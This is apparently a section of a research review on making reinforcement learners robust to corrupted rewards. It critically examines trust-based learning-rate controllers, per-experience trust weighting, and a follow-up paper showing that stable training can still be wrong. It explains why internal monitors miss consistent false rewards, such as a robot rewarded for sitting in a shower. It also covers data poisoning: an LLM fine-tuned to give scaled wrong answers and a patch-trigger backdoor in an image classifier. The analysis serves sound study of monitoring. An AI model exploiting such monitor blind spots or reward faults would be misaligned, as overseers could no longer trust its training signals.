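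A gentler approach rejects only the part of an update that lacks evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) starts from a fixed dataset and a working baseline policy. Its method copies the baseline wherever the data contain too few examples of an action in a given state, and optimises the new policy over the rest.

For example, suppose a baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The data contain 50, 40 and 3 examples of these actions, with estimated values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. A greedy learner would always take the third action, even though its estimate is based on only three examples. With a threshold of ten examples, the safe version keeps the third action at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to the second. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that may reduce the probability of a rarely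 tried action if it looks bad. The variant did better in experiments, but the proof of safety covers only the version that leaves the probabilities of such actions unchanged.

Adaptive control, a branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its model of a machine while running it, has an even simpler rule called a dead zone. The designer estimates the largest error that noise alone could cause, and the controller doesn't update its parameters when its prediction error is smaller than that. If a heater's temperature sensor can be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the controller ignores an error of 0.1 degrees but updates after an error of 0.5. Without the dead zone, the controller keeps adjusting to noise and its parameters can drift.

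The table applies these four mechanisms to two faults from earlier sections. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from experiments.

| Mechanism | Most advantages or updates have the wrong sign | Shower sensor always reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Takes small steps in the wrong direction | Moves steadily towards the shower |
| High-confidence improvement | Rejects most of the worse policies | Accepts a policy that goes to the shower |
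| Baseline bootstrapping | Protects only rarely tried actions | Accepts the shower after enough visits |
| Dead zone | Keeps making wrong updates while errors are large | Learns the false value, then stops |

The criticism is fair for many robust methods, but not for all of reinforcement learning. A newer approach is to monitor the learner's internal signals continuously during ordinary training, which is much less demanding than statistically testing every new policy.

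### A learning rate that depends on trust

Zhang, Su and Li's method adds a variable called meta-trust to PPO. It has three parts:

1. A monitor records recent TD errors and calculates their variance. A high variance means that the learner's value predictions have become erratic.
2. Meta-trust falls when the predictions are unstable and rises when they are stable. It falls faster than it rises. In the first version of the paper, the rates were 0.05 for falling and 0.02 for rising.
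3. The method scales the learning rate down when trust is low and restores it as trust recovers.

In a simplified version, the monitor computes the variance of the latest four TD errors and treats a value above 0.5 as unstable. Trust drops by 0.05 after an unstable reading and rises by 0.02 after a stable one, and the learning rate is multiplied directly by trust. In this example, a single false reward causes a TD error of 3.0.

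| Update | Latest four TD errors | Variance | Trust and share of normal learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 3.0 | 1.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.2, −0.2, 3.0, 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −0.2, 3.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.78 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3.0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

The false reward does its damage in update 2, when the learning rate is still at 95% of normal. Trust is lowest three updates later, when the new data are fine. A slow trust variable therefore gives poor protection against an isolated false reward and can only help when the corruption persists. Clipping or a truncated average handles the isolated case better.

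However, learning stops if the instability lasts too long. With these rates, trust falls towards zero whenever more than two in seven readings look unstable. A designer who sets the instability threshold too low gets an agent that hardly learns.

### The first set of experiments

The paper's first version tested the method on HalfCheetah, corrupting rewards with probability 0.5 and running each method with five random seeds. A run counted as a late failure if its return stayed below zero in the final evaluations. The comparison included PPO with a fixed learning-rate schedule, PPO with an adaptive learning rate, and a version of the new method that could lose trust but never regain it.

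| Method | Average final return | Standard deviation | Worst run | Late failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −6.3 | 6.2 | −15.9 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO, scheduled learning rate | 13.4 | 29.0 | −5.8 | 2 of 5 |
| PPO, adaptive learning rate | 29.5 | 57.0 | −6.8 | 2 of 5 |
| Trust without recovery | −43.9 | 113.1 | −242.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Trust with recovery | 61.6 | 104.7 | −26.3 | 1 of 5 |

Failures dropped only from two runs to one, which is too small a difference to support the first version's claim of a fundamental improvement in reliability. The gap in average return between the full method and the adaptive learning rate is 32 points, with a standard error of about 53, so it could easily be due to chance. The full method is meant to prevent disasters, but its worst run was worse than the worst run of each of the three PPO baselines.

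All these returns are very low for HalfCheetah. In a later experiment by the same first author, ordinary PPO scored about 805 with 30% of its rewards corrupted. The agents in the table had barely learned to run, so the experiment is weak evidence about protecting a policy that works.

A second comparison in the same version gave the opposite result. Under steady corruption, the agent averaged 127 with one late failure without the controller, and 89 with two late failures with a strong one. When the corruption probability rose from 0.2 to 0.6 during training, the agent averaged 19 without the controller and 21 with it. The controlled runs varied less, and their worst result was about 0 instead of −42. This is the most encouraging result for the method, but it also comes from five seeds per agent.

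The first version also called it essential that trust fall faster than it rises. When both rates were 0.03, the average return fell from 62 to 30 and late failures rose from one run to two. The paper attributed this to trust collapsing and staying low. Given the same readings, however, equal rates would always keep trust at least as high, because it would fall more slowly (0.03 instead of 0.05) and recover more quickly (0.03 instead of 0.02). The readings may have got worse in those runs, or the difference may be luck. The worst run was better with equal rates, at −10 instead of −26.

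### The revised experiments

The revised version reports a different kind of test, the sign-flipping experiment described earlier. This experiment starts from agents that already perform well, so it avoids the problem of agents that never learned the task. Zhang, Su and Li compared final returns and recovery from 23 checkpoints.

The controller had a better final return from 13 checkpoints and a worse one from 10. On recovery, it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 11. If each comparison were a coin toss, the controller would win at least 13 of 23 about a third of the time and at least 12 half the time. It would have needed about 17 wins to make luck an unlikely explanation. The revised results therefore provide no evidence that the controller helps, although it could still have a small benefit.

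The revised experiments also differ from the method because their controller monitors the agent's returns, not the variance of its TD errors. The results therefore don't show whether TD errors are a useful signal. The rewards in this test were correct, even though the abstract refers to reward corruption.

The difference matters because a controller that monitors returns depends on correct rewards. If the advantages have the wrong signs but the rewards are correct, a falling return is direct evidence that something is wrong. If the rewards are false, the return is false too, and in the shower example it would look excellent. Success in the sign-flipping test would therefore not have shown that the controller could cope with corrupted rewards.

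### Trust in each experience

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, use a more selective form of trust. Zhang, Su and Li's method slows all learning at once, whereas this one can give different experiences different weights. It follows a general scheme called Monitor-Trust-Regulator:

- The monitor measures how the policy has behaved over the latest 50 updates. It looks at how much the action probabilities have drifted, whether the preferred action has stayed the same, and how much the policy's entropy has varied.
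- Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator sorts these measurements into two clusters, one of which it treats as stable. An experience's trust is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable cluster.
- The regulator multiplies the experience's training loss by its trust. An experience with a trust of 0.3 has 30% of its normal weight.

The method needs no labels that say which rewards are false. Its assumption is that unreliable experiences make the policy change erratically.

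The main tests used PPO on HalfCheetah with five seeds and 300,000 steps. In the random test, a random number replaced each reward with probability 0.3. In the state-dependent test, this happened only when the robot was in a certain region of states.

| Corruption | PPO, average return | PPO with trust, average return |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 805 | 854 |
| State-dependent | 1,054 | 1,914 |

The 50-point gain under random corruption could be due to chance, since the runs' standard deviations of 137 and 103 give it a standard error of about 77. The worst result did rise, from 383 to 634. However, a simpler version that monitored only policy drift averaged 837 with a worst result of 711, so the extra measurements may not be worth taking.

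The gain under state-dependent corruption is much larger and is the best evidence for any of these controllers, but the experiment is still a limited test of systematic error. Inside the affected region, 70% of the rewards were correct and the rest were fresh random numbers, so the same state gave different readings on different visits. A monitor can detect that kind of inconsistency, but there is none to detect in the shower, where the reading is the same every time.

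Zhang and colleagues also tracked how trust changed over time. It fell while rewards were corrupted midway through training and recovered afterwards. Under zero-mean Gaussian noise, it stayed moderate or high, as it should. In a third test, every reward had the wrong sign for the first 30% of training. Trust was low at first and rose once the signs were correct.

This third result is puzzling. Reversed rewards are consistent, and on HalfCheetah they define an ordinary task, running backwards. The agent cannot tell from its experience that its designers wanted the opposite. The disruption comes when the rewards change sign, yet trust rose after that point. Trust was probably low at first because policies change quickly early in training. Comparing this curve with one from a run with correct rewards throughout would settle the question.

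### Does entropy detect bias or only early training?

The same doubt applies more strongly to an experiment with labelled images. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to recognise digits for 20,000 steps. For the first 6,000 steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. All labels were correct after that, and the network reached about 98% accuracy.

The entropy of the network's predictions, recorded at each step, distinguished biased steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.81. This means a randomly chosen biased step had an 81% chance of having higher entropy than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

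But entropy also falls in ordinary training. It is 2.3 for an untrained network that gives all ten digits equal probability, and about 0.14 for one that gives 98% to a single digit and splits the rest. Since all the biased steps came first, any quantity that falls during training will separate them from the clean steps. Even the number of steps remaining, counted down from 20,000, would get a perfect score of 1.

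One simple control would be to train a network on correct labels throughout and measure how well entropy separates its first 6,000 steps from the later ones. Another would be to put the wrong labels in the middle or at the end of training. Without such controls, the score of 0.81 is no evidence that entropy detects bias.

Zhang and colleagues also interpret the low entropy after step 6,000 as lasting damage from the false labels, which they call epistemic lock-in. But the network is 98% accurate, and a healthy network with that accuracy should have low entropy. And if high entropy is the sign of biased training, it is unclear why low entropy would be a sign of its after-effects.

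### A consistent lie looks trustworthy

Better controls could improve these experiments, but internal monitors would still have a basic limit. The mirror-image environments in Everitt and colleagues' proof have opposite true rewards but give the agent identical observations and observed rewards. Learning that is right in one environment is therefore wrong in the other, yet the learner's history and parameters are the same in both, apart from chance. An internal monitor calculates its signal from that history and those parameters, so it must give the same result in both environments, whatever signal or threshold it uses.

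Zhang and colleagues argue that momentary signals such as the reward or the loss can fail to reveal unreliable feedback, and that slower patterns in the learning process can provide the missing evidence. This is true in some environments, but if two histories are identical, their slow patterns are too. They accept that internal signals may fail against an adversary that adapts to the learner, but the mirror images show that these signals can fail even when the fault is fixed.

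A variance-based monitor may be harmful in practice, as illustrated by the contrast between the house robot in the shower and an uncorrupted but noisy sensor in the kitchen.

- In the shower, the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, its value estimate approaches 10. Once it gets there, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 at every step, and so is the variance.
- In the kitchen, the sensor misses 20% of successful cleanings. Cleaning ends the episode, so the robot learns a value of 0.8. The TD error is then +0.2 four times out of five and −0.8 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16.

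A learner that assigns trust based on how steady its TD errors are will therefore assign full trust to the shower and less than full trust to the kitchen, even though the shower's false reward does the most harm.

*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), a follow-up first posted in March and rewritten in October, comes close to accepting this. The main text no longer relies on a trust variable. Zhang argues that stable training shows only that a learner has adapted to the signal it receives, and that internal measures can't establish whether the signal is right.

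If a fault adds a constant to every gradient, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss can converge smoothly to the wrong value. Suppose the correct value of a parameter θ is 3 and the true gradient is θ − 3, but a fault adds 1 to every gradient. The learner settles where θ − 3 + 1 = 0, at θ = 2. If it starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, it is within about 0.01 of 2 after 50 updates. The updates shrink smoothly, so training appears to have finished even though the parameter is off by about 1.

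In the clearest experiment, Zhang fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. This was supervised training, without rewards. For questions that mentioned terms such as percentages, ratios or fractions, the final answer in the training data was 1.25 times the correct one. Other questions had correct answers.

| Steps with wrong answers | Training loss | Accuracy on affected questions | Accuracy on other questions |
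|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67.1% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6.5% | 68.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6.4% | 69.6% |

The loss fell by 97% while the model learned to give wrong answers. A monitor that used low, steady loss as a sign of reliable learning would have rated the learning as increasingly reliable throughout. The false solutions kept the original reasoning and added a final scaling step, so the model may still have been able to solve the problems.

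The reinforcement-learning experiments in the same paper are less clear. Zhang trained PPO agents on Hopper for a million steps and then subtracted 1 from every reward. True returns fell by 30% to 42%, depending on how long the shift lasted, with no numerical breakdown. Zhang states that the shift doesn't change the sign of the advantage, but on Hopper it can, because a fall ends the episode. Suppose the robot can lunge and earn 4 per step for 20 steps before falling, or hop steadily and earn 1.5 per step for 100 steps. Without discounting, the totals are 80 and 150. After the shift they are 60 and 50, so lunging becomes the better choice. Constant shifts caused the same problem in CartPole.

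Zhang also flipped the signs of advantages on Hopper and Walker2d. At a flip probability of 0.3, the effects were small or inconsistent, and Walker2d's returns rose by 5% to 15%. At 0.7, returns on both tasks had fallen by 98% after a million steps. Zhang counts this as another case of apparently normal learning, because the updates stayed active and nothing diverged. But the rewards were correct, so anyone watching the agent's return would have seen the failure.

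### Errors that leave a trace

The sign-flipping results suggest that internal monitors can still catch the many errors that change the learner's history in a recognisable way, although the mirror-image argument rules out a monitor that catches every error. Runaway value estimates are visible in the learner's own numbers, as Bu and colleagues' early warnings showed. Wrong updates with correct rewards make the return fall. If a reward sensor breaks halfway through training, predictions that used to be accurate start to fail.

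Each of these cases depends on an assumption from outside the data. To detect the broken sensor, a designer has to assume that the earlier rewards were right and that the task hasn't changed. Suppose the robot has learned that cleaning the kitchen is worth 1, and the reward reading drops to 0. The TD error is −1 whether the sensor has failed or the robot's brush has fallen off.

A lower learning rate protects what the robot has learned in the first case, but in the second the robot should change its estimate quickly. A controller that slows its updates after every surprise will adapt slowly whenever the world changes. The trust variable can't distinguish the two cases because it measures how surprising the data are, not what caused the surprise.

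A monitor could instead prompt someone to collect independent evidence. Zhang tested whether such evidence helps in a simulated search for the best experimental conditions, using 19 runs in which the learner wrongly preferred region A to a better region, B. Adding up to ten correct observations from random places never changed the ranking. One observation from near B corrected it in 13 runs, and five corrected it in all 19.

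A similar test used a network that had learned to associate a small, meaningless patch with pictures of cars. Adding the patch changed 34% of its predictions on pictures of other things. Further training on correctly labelled pictures, half of them non-cars with the patch, reduced this to 10%. Training on the same pictures without the patch reduced it only to about 25%. In both tests, the experimenter already knew the learner's error and chose the training evidence to correct it. An internal alarm that detects only unstable learning would not identify the error, and the errors in these tests were stable.
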